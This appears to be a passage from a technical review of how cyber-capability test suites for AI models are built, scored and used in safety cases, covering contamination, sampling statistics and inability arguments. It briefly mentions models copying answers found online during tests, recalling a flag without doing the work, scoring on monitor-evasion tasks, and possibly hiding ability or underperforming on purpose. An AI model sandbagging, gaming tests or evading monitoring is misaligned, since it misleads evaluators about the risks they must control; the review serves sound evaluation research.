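Changes to code don't always make a flaw harder to find. One edit raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%, although that may be only three extra successes in thirty attempts. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports both gains and losses, and attributes the gains to the removal of misleading clues. Robustness to edits also varies between systems. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most of the older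 detectors tested did worse on rewritten code, but one lost only 0.1% on average. *SoK* (2025) compared seven detectors and found little correlation between accuracy on unchanged code and resistance to edits.

### Telling a new challenge from a known one

Variants also help deal with contamination, because a model that has memorised a solution may not recognise the challenge in a new form. Gekker and colleagues propose that a variant is different enough if linking it to the known challenge is harder than solving it. In that case, memory gives the model no useful shortcut.

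Variants of simple challenges pass the test easily, but variants of difficult ones rarely do. A puzzle that takes a minute to solve counts as new if recognising its resemblance to a published one would take two minutes. An exploit that would take an expert three months counts as new only if spotting the resemblance would take even longer. The challenges that matter most for a high capability threshold are therefore the hardest to create by altering old ones.

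Gekker and colleagues say that their condition is "difficult to ascertain in practice" but don't explain why. One likely reason is that a builder would have to compare two difficulties for the model, and human difficulty grades predict those poorly. The linking also happens inside the model, where it may leave no trace, and outside evaluators seldom know what the training data contained. The answer can also change as models get better at recognizing a challenge despite altered details, so a variant that counts as new today may not next year.

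Evaluators therefore look for indirect signs of contamination. One method is to compare a model's results on flaws published before and after its training data ends. Wang and colleagues did this for four models on CyberGym and found no statistically significant difference, but the groups of newer flaws were small. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older challenges and 5.6% of the 142 newer ones, a difference compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of about eight percentage points. The problem is worse for smaller suites. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had only three flaws that were newer than some model's training data, and a comparison based on them would mostly have reflected how hard those three were. That suite instead tries to limit memorisation by requiring a result that involves randomly chosen values, so a model can't simply repeat a published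 exploit.

Using only recent challenges reduces the risk that they were in a model's training data, but it leaves far fewer to choose from. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes SCONE-Bench, a suite of 405 programs from which thieves have stolen cryptocurrency. Only 20 were recent enough for its contamination-free subset.

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered agents in live competitions, whose challenges had no published solutions. The agents, which used models that are now dated, solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of those in the older NYU CTF Bench. Prior knowledge of the older challenges may explain the gap, or the live challenges may have been harder. To separate these explanations, the researchers told agents on the older suite not to use prior knowledge of the challenge. Successes fell from 49 of 360 attempts to 35, but a drop that large would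 occur by chance about one time in ten, and the instruction may also have discouraged legitimate use of general knowledge. Each live competition also happens only once, so a model released a month later can't take the same test.

Looking up an answer during the test is a different problem from contamination, and easier to detect. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search, its score on the old suite rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. According to the logs, it copied a flag from a public source in 63 cases and followed a published solution in eight. Blocking the internet prevents this, but Gekker and colleagues point out that real attackers have internet access, so the test becomes less realistic.

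Records of attempts are less helpful for detecting when a model relied on memory. Milner and colleagues found 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the model had recalled only nine of them. The real number could be much higher, because a model that remembers a published solution and carries it out step by step leaves the same record as one that worked out the solution itself.

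### Filtering and removing duplicates

CyberGym is the clearest public example of selection on a large scale. Wang and colleagues started with flaws that Google's automated testing service had found and applied three filters:

- Description: an AI model discarded flaws whose records didn't give enough information about the location and cause, or which mixed several fixes. When people checked 300 of its decisions, its precision was 96%.
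- Reproducibility: the input that triggers the flaw had to crash the old version of the program and not the repaired one.
- Duplication: the researchers removed challenges that shared a fix, and programs with similar logic, which they identified by comparing where the crashes occurred.

The last filter removes repeats of the same flaw but keeps challenges that need the same skill. A suite should have several challenges that test the same ability, but this means that the 1,507 challenges are not all independent tests. The filters also missed some weak challenges. When Zhu and colleagues drew their own sample, they excluded 151 CyberGym challenges because an empty file could trigger the flaw or because the crash occurred in the same place as another challenge's crash.

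Automatic filtering makes large suites practical. CVE-Bench was built by hand and includes only free software that isn't tied to one platform. Each flaw took between 5 and 24 hours to reproduce, according to Yan. At that rate, a suite the size of CyberGym would take roughly 7,500 to 36,000 hours. Building by hand is probably worth the time for the few challenges closest to a threshold, where a single faulty item could change the decision.

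Pooling existing suites takes the least work, but the combined suite inherits their faults. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, include 23 challenges that they describe as saturated, which add to the total but hardly help to compare strong models.

### Small subsets and adaptive selection

Running a full suite costs money, so builders also look for a smaller set that gives the same result. The simplest approach is to take a random sample, and Wang and colleagues provide one with 300 CyberGym challenges, about a fifth of the suite. A model that would solve 20% of the full suite will usually score between 16% and 24% on a sample like this.

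Other methods choose the most informative challenges, using item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each challenge *j* a difficulty *b* and a sharpness *a*, which describes how abruptly success rises with ability. The probability of success is then:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The information that one attempt provides about a model's ability is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving the challenge and *a* is the challenge's sharpness, meaning how steeply that chance rises with ability. For a given sharpness, the information is highest when the model has an even chance. A challenge that the model solves half the time is about 13 times as informative as an equally sharp one that it solves 2% of the time.

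Adaptive selection chooses each challenge during the test, using the model's results so far. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes a procedure in which the evaluator estimates the model's ability, runs the challenge with the highest expected information, updates the estimate and repeats. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that token costs fell by a factor of about ten with a version that also considers price. The advantage of adaptive selection shrinks as the test gets longer. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) tested it on coding tasks and found that the methods compared gave similar results after about 40 tasks. Gekker and colleagues accept that adaptive suites can yield more information but caution that these suites may be inconsistent, since two models may face different challenges.

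Ndzomga's method is simpler and keeps the challenges fixed. It retains only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Such reduced sets preserved the ranking of agents well, with correlations of 0.90 or more under the best selection methods. They were much worse at predicting scores, especially for agents that ran on unfamiliar software. This is a serious limitation for safety decisions, which depend on whether a model has reached a threshold, not on how it ranks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) similarly distinguishes estimating a score from supporting the same decision as the full benchmark. An evaluator who wants a subset to support the same decision also has to settle which groups of tasks it must cover, which errors are acceptable and when to withhold a verdict.

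The method also needs many tasks of medium difficulty, which the hardest security suites lack. Yan reports that, of the seven models tested on ExploitGym, the third-best solved 54 challenges and the four weakest solved at most 15 each. A challenge reaches a 30% pass rate only if at least three of the seven models solve it, which must include at least one of these five, so no more than 114 of the 898 challenges could qualify. The filter would discard nearly all the challenges that only the best models could solve and all those that none could, so the reduced suite would not show whether a new model could suddenly solve challenges that no earlier model had.

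### Biases in selection

Builders who want a suite to last often keep the challenges that current models fail, as OpenAI did with those that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. This is reasonable for tracking progress, but it distorts comparisons with the model used to filter the challenges. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 challenges and attempts each once. If the builder keeps the hundred or so that it failed, its recorded score on the new suite is zero, although it would solve about half on a second try. An equally capable model would score about 50% and wrongly appear much better. Builders can reduce this error by having the model attempt each challenge several times before they choose which to keep.

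Keeping only the challenges that a model fails also raises the share that are broken. One study could not use eight of the 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench. If a model solved 80% of the remaining 192, it would fail about 38. A builder who kept every failure would have a suite of 46 challenges, including eight (17%) that nobody could solve.

Commercial interest can also bias the choice. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) note that evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks on which the system does badly, because a low score helps a developer to release it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with variants, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate ranged from about 25% to 55%, depending on which of the 21 natural edits they applied. This suggests that a builder could lower a model's score substantially by choosing among variants, without changing the flaws, the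 vulnerability types or the stated difficulty. The bias can also be unintentional, for example if a team under pressure looks harder for faults in the challenges its model solved than in those it failed.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders validate the choice of tasks, or that evaluators follow a task standard. To detect this bias, the outsiders would need to see which challenges the evaluators rejected and why, because a biased selection can still consist entirely of fair challenges. For the same reason, a standard that covers only the quality of individual tasks would not reveal the bias.

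## Overlap between challenges and the combining of scores

After choosing which areas and difficulty levels to test, builders have to decide how many challenges should test the same thing. Gekker and colleagues recommend some overlap because many challenges contain hidden assumptions about how a model will approach them. When an assumption is wrong, a capable model may fail or a weak one may pass.

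In one case they cite, a CTF challenge gave a model a file and asked it to extract the flag. The model wrote a command and the output it expected, which contained the correct flag, then submitted that flag without running the command. It had evidently seen the challenge in training. The challenge's author had assumed that a player could learn the flag only from the file. Claude's trouble with the animated aquarium shows the opposite error, since few people would expect a login screen to stop a competent player.

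Evaluators can use a second challenge of the same kind to check the result of the first. If a model passes one memory-corruption challenge but fails four similar ones, they have reason to examine how it passed.

### Repeated attempts and different challenges

AI agents choose their actions partly at random, so the same agent may solve a challenge on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeating the challenge reduces the effect of this randomness on the score. Evaluators need a different challenge to expose a hidden assumption in the original one, because that assumption is the same on every attempt.

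Suppose a model solves a certain kind of challenge 30% of the time. If the results are independent, it will fail all of three different challenges with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34, and all of ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. Three failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that a model's success rate is below 30%, while ten in a row are fairly strong evidence.

Ten attempts at a single challenge can be much less informative. "30% of the time" could mean that the model has a 30% chance on every challenge, or that it always solves three challenges in ten and never solves the others. The probability that all ten attempts fail depends on which is true:

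| Test | 30% chance on every challenge | Always solves 30% of challenges, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts at one challenge | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| One attempt at each of ten challenges | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on 128 programming tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks in every run, 83 in none, and 35 in some. Its overall success rate was 19.5%. If it had had that chance on every task, it would have failed all eight runs on about 23 tasks, not 83. More attempts at the same tasks would have revealed little about this agent.

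Security challenges can produce more mixed results. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's Atomic challenges at least once but averaged only 56% on the evasion challenges. It must therefore have solved some evasion challenges on some attempts and failed the same ones on others, so a single run of each would have been a poor measure of its ability.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to get more consistent results. In a simple true-or-false example, a model at temperature zero always gets a question right if it previously did so more than half the time, and always gets the other questions wrong. The effect on an agent is less predictable because an agent takes many steps, but a temperature of zero could similarly make a challenge that a model solves 40% of the time look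 impossible for it.

### What overlap costs

More overlap means less coverage for the same budget, and builders also have to divide that budget between new challenges and repeated attempts at existing ones. Miller gives a formula that helps with this choice. If a suite has *n* independent challenges and the model attempts each *K* times, the variance of its average score is:

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

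*V* is how much the model's true success rate varies across challenges, and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same challenge. Repeating attempts shrinks only the *W* term, while adding new challenges shrinks both terms.

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes *V* 1/12 and *W* 1/6. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, then works out as follows:

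| Test | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 challenges, once each | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 challenges, six times each | 120 | 7.5 points |
| 20 challenges, any number of times | No limit | At least 6.5 points |
| 120 challenges, once each | 120 | 4.6 points |

An attempt on a new challenge improves precision more than a repeat of an existing one. But when each new challenge takes a specialist 5 to 24 hours to build, as in CVE-Bench, a few repeats will often improve precision with less work. The gain from further repeats falls off quickly. In this example, six attempts already achieve most of the reduction that repetition can bring.

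### Suites that look larger than they are

Overlap also makes results correlated, because a model that solves one challenge is more likely to solve others like it. An evaluator who treats every result as independent will overestimate how much evidence the suite provides.

The mistake is easiest to see with repeated attempts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 48%, whichever way they analysed the data. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while correctly grouping them by task gave 7.3 points. The incorrect figure kept shrinking as they added attempts, even though the test still had only 20 tasks.

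Different challenges can be related too. Miller calls a group of related questions a cluster and shows how to calculate a standard error that allows for clusters. In one reading test, 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, and the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the uncorrected one. For a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, the corrected error was 1.9 times the uncorrected one, so the 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 unrelated ones. In another reading test, the correction was only 10%.

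Cyber suites have obvious clusters, such as variants of one challenge, flaws in one program or objectives on one phone. CyberGym's 1,507 challenges come from 188 projects, an average of eight per project. If results within a project had a correlation of 0.2, which is only a guess, the suite would be about as statistically precise as 630 independent challenges, by the usual approximation. Uneven project sizes would reduce that number further. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which would take a suite's builders almost no effort.

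Correlation matters even more when a model fails everything. Suppose ten challenges run on the same server software, and there is a 20% chance that something about that software makes the model fail all of them. Otherwise the model has a 37.5% chance of solving each challenge independently, so its overall chance of solving any one challenge is still 30%. The probability that it fails all ten is now about 21%, compared with 3% if the challenges were fully independent. Ten similar challenges therefore protect well against bad luck only if they differ in the details that might make a model fail.

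How much overlap matters depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. With enough repeated attempts, an evaluator can measure benchmark accuracy almost perfectly, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain because the test contains only some of the possible questions. Safety decisions nearly always depend on generalized accuracy, since attackers will not restrict themselves to the systems in the suite. The error bars for generalized accuracy are wider, but they are still calculated as if the challenges were a random sample of the wider set, when builders actually choose them by judgement.

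### Error bars on small suites

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that many agent benchmarks report a single run per agent, with no measure of uncertainty. Adding standard error bars is an improvement, but *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that these are usually far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Most hand-built cyber suites are that small.

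The usual formula can also give absurd results. If a model solves nine of ten challenges, the formula gives a 95% interval from 71% to 109%, while an exact method gives about 56% to 99.7%. If the model solves none of the ten, the formula gives an error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model could never succeed. AISI considers the samples in its own cyber tests large enough to show that success rises with the computing budget, but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

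Comparing two models is easier if both attempt the same challenges. Challenges that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so comparing their results challenge by challenge removes some of the chance variation from the choice of challenges. Even so, small gaps are hard to detect. In Miller's example with 198 questions and one attempt at each, a real gap between two models has to be about 13 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Ten attempts at each question reduce that to 7.5 points. On FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, the gap between Astra and Sol was 23 points, which is too large to dismiss as noise unless the challenges are very strongly related.

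*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, is an example of fuller reporting. It ran each model five times on each task and reported one interval for the choice of tasks and another for the variation between runs. It also counted the tasks that each model solved at least once and those that it solved all five times.

### From challenge results to a suite result

These counts answer different questions about the same attempts. The main ways to combine results are:

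- **Average success:** the share of attempts that succeed, usually averaged over challenges. It describes what to expect from a single attempt.
- **Solved at least once:** the share of challenges with any success. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k.
- **Solved every time:** the share of challenges with no failures. The corresponding chance for *k* attempts is pass^k.
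- **Partial credit:** a score for the steps that a model completes, even if it never reaches the objective.
- **Profile by area:** a separate result for each capability or vulnerability type.

If a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at a challenge, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%, and its chance of ten successes is about six in a million. Someone who sees only one of these figures could judge the model mediocre, excellent or useless, depending on which one it is. Evaluators should calculate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for each challenge before averaging, because applying the formula to a suite's average success rate would wrongly assume that the model has the same chance on every challenge.

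The right measure depends on the attacker. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that criminals who can try many targets, with little risk from failure, need to succeed only occasionally. It recommends measuring expected cost per success for these attackers, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In one Irregular challenge involving a misused cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. At $3.81 per run, that comes to $224 per success, so Irregular treats the challenge as practically solved. An evaluator who made only 20 attempts would have had about a 71% chance of seeing no successes.

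For a state-backed group attacking one well-monitored target, by contrast, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and permanently close the route. For that threat, Irregular considers a high chance of success within a few attempts more important than cost. A "solved at least once" score would exaggerate the danger from such a group, while an average would understate the danger from the criminals.

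Whether to give partial credit also depends on the threat. Gekker and colleagues consider full completion a sensible measure for an AI system acting alone, but credit for individual steps a better one for a system that helps a human attacker, who may be able to complete the remaining steps. However, averaging partial credit can mislead. A model that completes half the steps of every challenge would get the same 50% as one that solves half the challenges and makes no progress on the rest, though the first has solved none. FrontierCyber avoids this by recording partial progress separately from solutions.

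### Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra

Irregular's private suites show how much the choice of measure can matter. The Atomic challenges each test a narrow skill, while CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can combine such skills in a long operation. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the suite's builders study real incidents, map the attackers' decisions and dependencies, and create new simulated networks around them. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive.

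The table combines three of Irregular's reports, including Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of an older model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The first four rows give average success.

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attacks | 79% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
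| Atomic: evasion | 49% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 0% | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| Scenarios solved at least once | 0 | 7 of 11 | Not reported | 9 of 10 |

Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, and it solved 90% of the scenarios (nine) at least once. If each scenario counts equally, its average on those nine was about 66%. It could have solved all nine about two-thirds of the time, or solved five every time and the other four on fewer than a quarter of attempts. The second pattern would be more worrying for anyone defending against an attacker with only one chance, because the model could carry out five of the operations reliably. Irregular doesn't report how many scenarios Astra solved on every attempt. It also doesn't report the number of attempts, which matters because more attempts can only raise the count of scenarios solved at least once.

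The simple average of the three Atomic areas rose only from 77% for Sol in September to 84% for Astra, while the average on CyScenarioBench more than doubled. The older model averaged 69% across the Atomic areas but solved no scenarios, so its skill at separate steps was a poor guide to whether it could combine them. Irregular adds, however, that different supporting software might have brought out more ability.

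Evasion scores have barely changed across the three models. This matters to defenders who rely on monitoring, but they could not see it from a total score.

The two columns for Sol show that small differences in score may not mean much. Nominally the same model scored 4 to 6 points lower in every Atomic area in September than in July, and Irregular gives no reason. Astra's evasion result is very slightly better than Sol's September result but worse than Sol's July result.

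### One total or a profile

The usual objection to a single total is that it can hide a dangerous strength in one area. A model that solved Cybench's two binary exploitation challenges and nothing else would score 5%. If evaluators weighted the six categories equally, it would score 17%. A reader could not tell from either number that the model had solved everything in the category closest to building exploits. Gekker and colleagues argue more generally that evaluators can determine only from the threat model whether a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks is dangerous.

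Results from CAIBench are just as uneven. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report success rates of about 70% on security knowledge questions, 20% to 40% in multi-step attack-and-defence contests, and 22% on robotic targets. An overall average would depend heavily on how many knowledge questions the collection contained.

An average also doesn't show whether a model has the combination of capabilities an attack needs. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* explains that an attacker can usually carry out a threat in several ways, each of which needs its own set of capabilities, and that a model poses the risk if it has any one complete set. Suppose an attacker must get into a network, by either exploitation or phishing, and then move through it, and that a score of 50% is enough for each capability. A model that scores 90% on exploitation, 10% on phishing and 60% on movement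 can carry out the attack. A model that scores 90% on both exploitation and phishing but 10% on movement can't, even though its average is higher (63% compared with 53%).

Irregular accepts that a single number loses detail but argues that people often need one for practical reasons, since somebody has to make a decision, often without being a security expert. It suggests plotting a model's success rate at each difficulty level and reporting the level at which the rate falls below a preset figure, such as 10%. This is better than a plain average because the result refers to a level of skill.

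The method can still miss large differences. On FrontierCyber in September, both Sol and Astra fell below 10% only between Hard and Elite, so they would get roughly the same capability level, although Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges overall. With a 35% cut-off, Astra would be below the cut-off at Medium, above it at Hard and below it again at Elite, so the method would not give a single answer.

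Gekker and colleagues agree that the result must be legible but expect it usually to include several scores. This seems better than a single total for decisions about danger. A short profile of scores is still easy to read, particularly if the decision maker agrees in advance which results, in which areas or combinations of areas, would trigger action. But each area then needs enough overlapping challenges to be judged on its own, so a profile requires more challenges than a total of the same precision.

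A profile also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a suite has ten areas and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly appearing dangerous, a harmless model will set off at least one alarm about 40% of the time. Retesting any flagged area with new challenges, and acting only if it is flagged again, would reduce that to about 2.5%. It would also miss more real dangers, since a test that detects 80% of dangerous strengths would detect only 64% if each had to be flagged twice.

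## The argument from failing a suite to lacking the capability

When a model fails nearly everything in a suite, its developer usually wants to conclude that the model would also fail on systems outside the suite. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that developers tend to leave this step unstated. They say what they will do if a model can perform the test tasks, and they assume that a model that can't perform them is unlikely to be dangerous. Written out for one vulnerability type, the argument is:

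1. Failure: the model scored below the suite's pass mark.
2. Full ability: the evaluators brought out as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could.
3. Representativeness: the suite's challenges represent the vulnerability type as attackers would meet it.
4. Pass mark: a model at the capability threshold would have reached the pass mark.
5. Therefore, the model would fail unseen challenges of that type.

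The conclusion that a model lacks the capability could mean that it would fail every unseen challenge or that it would succeed too rarely to reach the threshold. No finite suite can show the first, so only the second, weaker reading is reasonable, and it allows for some successes. If the threshold is a 10% success rate, as in the example from Gekker and colleagues, a model that succeeds 3% of the time lacks the capability but will still break into some systems.

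The easiest premise to check is that the model failed the suite, although a broken server or a grading error can produce a false failure. The other premises are harder to check because each depends on information that isn't in the test results.

### A safety case for cyber inability

Goemans and colleagues have published the most detailed version of this argument. They offer a template for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries already use safety cases. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for a hypothetical model and present it as a proof of concept that spells out what developers already imply when they cite low test scores.

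The template consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. Claims at the top are broad, and those at the bottom are specific enough for a test result to support. Ways to move down include decomposition, which splits a claim into parts, and substitution, which replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, nobody can directly test the claim "this model is poor at finding vulnerabilities", so the developer substitutes "this model failed a suite of vulnerability-discovery challenges".

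Each move works only if an extra statement, called a side-claim, is true. A decomposition assumes that the parts cover everything, and the substitution above assumes that the suite and the test conditions represent the real world. A developer's case can therefore be weak even if the test result is indisputable, because these side-claims may be poorly supported.

The template works down from the top like this:

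1. The main claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer splits it into conventional attacks, which experts understand, and novel ones. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer has to watch for novel attacks after release and be ready to withdraw the model.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with no security training, uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
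3. The developer substitutes two suites of CTF challenges for this scenario, one for discovery and one for exploitation. These are proxy tasks, concrete tasks on which results should track the broader ability. The discovery tasks range from locating a known flaw from a short description to finding complex new flaws that existing tools miss. The exploitation tasks include attacks on websites and operating systems.
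4. Human attackers provide the pass mark for each suite. The template has seven tiers of attacker, and a model is a concern if it lifts someone to a higher tier. Here the next tier is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
5. The developer runs the suites and argues that the scores reflect the model's full ability.

Some of the side-claims have no supporting evidence. For example, Goemans and colleagues assume that they have identified all the main ways a test can fail to bring out a model's ability.

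They also name eight defeaters, which are reasons a claim may be false or unsupported despite the evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each defeater would hold up.

| Defeater | What it threatens | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks may do harm before monitoring catches them | Plan for novel attacks | 71% |
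| Developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model | Plan for novel attacks | 67% |
| Governments may keep some attack methods secret | Representativeness | 69% |
| Evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly on | Representativeness | 66% |
| Combined scores may miss real capability | Pass mark | 68% |
| Evaluators can't see every improvement that others make to a model | Full ability | 62% |
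| Attackers may have better training data | Full ability | 73% |
| A model may hide its ability despite fine-tuning | Full ability | 19% |

The numbers are weak evidence. They come from 50 simulated experts, all played by the small language model GPT-4o-mini, which gave probabilities and revised them over several rounds. Ten repetitions produced similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, but copies of one model can give similar answers that are wrong. Barrett and colleagues had checked the method on 100 forecasting questions about public events, a different task from judging objections to an argument. They also expect developers could reduce most of these doubts with more work. The table is more useful as a guide to where the argument is open to objection, and every premise except that the model failed the suite has at least one defeater.

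### Full ability

How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues define ordinary under-elicitation as effort that falls short of what the attacker in the scenario could foreseeably manage. Their technical non-expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks, while their best-resourced states spend between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation and may take years. Two weeks of testing with standard tools could be adequate for the non-expert but far from adequate for those states.

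A model solved Irregular's cryptographic challenge in 1.7% of runs, at $3.81 per run. Someone with $1,000 could pay for 262 runs and would have about a 99% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who wants to argue that a model can't help such a person therefore has to spend that person's whole budget on runs, or extrapolate to it from a smaller one.

Tools matter as much as money. Developers usually give an agent a command line and hacking software, but Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that they have no standard way of doing this, which makes results hard to compare. Poor tools also make agents look less capable than they are. The clearest measurement of this effect comes from outside security, in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which studied agents that operate phones. Removing the screenshots that the agents rely on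 cut unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1% of cases because the agents became less capable, not more careful. The share of cases in which they failed to do anything relevant rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. A security agent without a working debugger could look harmless for the same reason.

For the most demanding scenarios, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to combine fine-tuning (training a model further on examples of a task) with better prompts and supporting software, and to refine all three on practice challenges. They want evaluators to continue until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more effort brings little improvement.

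Meeting this stopping rule shows only that the evaluators have run out of ideas. Someone else may find a better technique a month after release, and attackers have reason to keep their improvements secret. A state might also have a private database of vulnerabilities that would be better training material than anything the evaluators have.

However, evaluators can test a version of the model that has had no safety training, and they can fine-tune it, while members of the public may have only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart, who are sceptical of most such arguments, accept that this could justify the full-ability premise for misuse by people. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or if someone steals them, so an inability argument that relies on it depends partly on the developer's security.

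A model might also deliberately underperform, so a complete case needs separate evidence that it did not.

### Representativeness

Goemans and colleagues ask for proxy tasks that are strong indicators of real ability. Barnett and Thiergart are stricter and require that success on the proxy be necessary for success on the dangerous task. If a model can reach the dangerous result by another route, it could fail the proxy and still do the harm.

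Hardly any security challenge meets the strict condition, because software can usually be attacked in several ways. Failing a challenge can still be good evidence that a model lacks the capability, though not proof. Failure is most informative when the challenge is easier than the real task and includes something that nearly every approach to that task requires, such as reading code and running commands. A builder who wants to argue convincingly that a model lacks a capability should therefore include easy challenges. Barrett and colleagues' checklist for developers gives a similar example, in which developers replace an unusually difficult proxy task with an easier one.

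Some kinds of unrealism strengthen the argument that a model lacks a capability because it failed the suite. CTF challenges specify exactly what to look for, and many cyber ranges have no defenders. A model that fails even with this help would probably do worse without it. Unrealistic restrictions weaken the argument, because a model that fails without internet access may succeed when an attacker provides it.

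Claims that a suite is representative most often rest on the opinion of specialists, who compare its challenges with the steps of a real attack. Specialists employed by the developer may share its wish to find the system safe, so Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing people to argue against the safety case, first from inside the company and then from outside it. They compare this to a trial, where the two lawyers are biased in opposite directions. They also cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile-defence system. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

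Outside experts still know mainly how people attack systems. This is a more serious problem when the model acts alone than when a person directs the attack, since the person has to think of the route. Barnett and Thiergart think the proxy premise might be justifiable for human misuse, but see no clear way to justify it for autonomous systems, which may find routes that don't require skill at the proxy tasks. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers models that work "without human intervention", so evaluations for that threshold can't avoid the harder, autonomous case.

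Goemans and colleagues suggest testing whether people can forecast how results will carry over to new conditions. For instance, evaluators could study a model's results on half of the challenges, record their predictions for the rest, and then run those. Unlike an expert's signature, accurate forecasts would be direct evidence that the evaluators understand what the suite measures.

Forecasting is too easy for a model that fails every challenge. Anyone can correctly predict 20 more failures without understanding why the model fails. A better test would use models that solve some of the challenges, and would take the new challenges from a different builder. Accurate forecasts would show that the suite's results carry over to new challenges for those models, but the evaluators would still have to assume that the same holds for the weaker model.

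No developer can test every attacker, method and target. Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the scenarios that demand the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a model that can't enable these is unlikely to enable harder ones. This approach saves a great deal of work and is probably sound for models that are weak in every area.

This argument assumes that tasks rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for people and models. Astra's results on FrontierCyber give reason to doubt this, since it solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. The order may also depend on who uses the model. A data analyst may get nothing from a half-finished exploit that an experienced attacker could complete in an afternoon. A test with novices would then miss the uplift to the expert, even though the expert's attack is more sophisticated. The Frontier Model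 Forum reports that developers' frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm.

Suites can also miss a capability by testing abilities separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this among the causes of failed evaluations, because dangerous behaviour may emerge only when components work together. The template's discovery and exploitation suites could both miss a model that is mediocre at each task but uses what it learned while finding a flaw to exploit it. A model might also use other models, released later, as tools, as *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned. A model that finds flaws but can't exploit them would become more dangerous once someone released a model that writes good exploits.

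### The pass mark

To interpret a score of 30% on a suite as evidence about risk, evaluators need to connect it to what attackers can do. Goemans and colleagues propose doing this with human baselines, which show how technical non-experts and apprentices perform on the same challenges with only internet search. If a non-expert with the model still does worse than an apprentice without it, the model is below the capability threshold.

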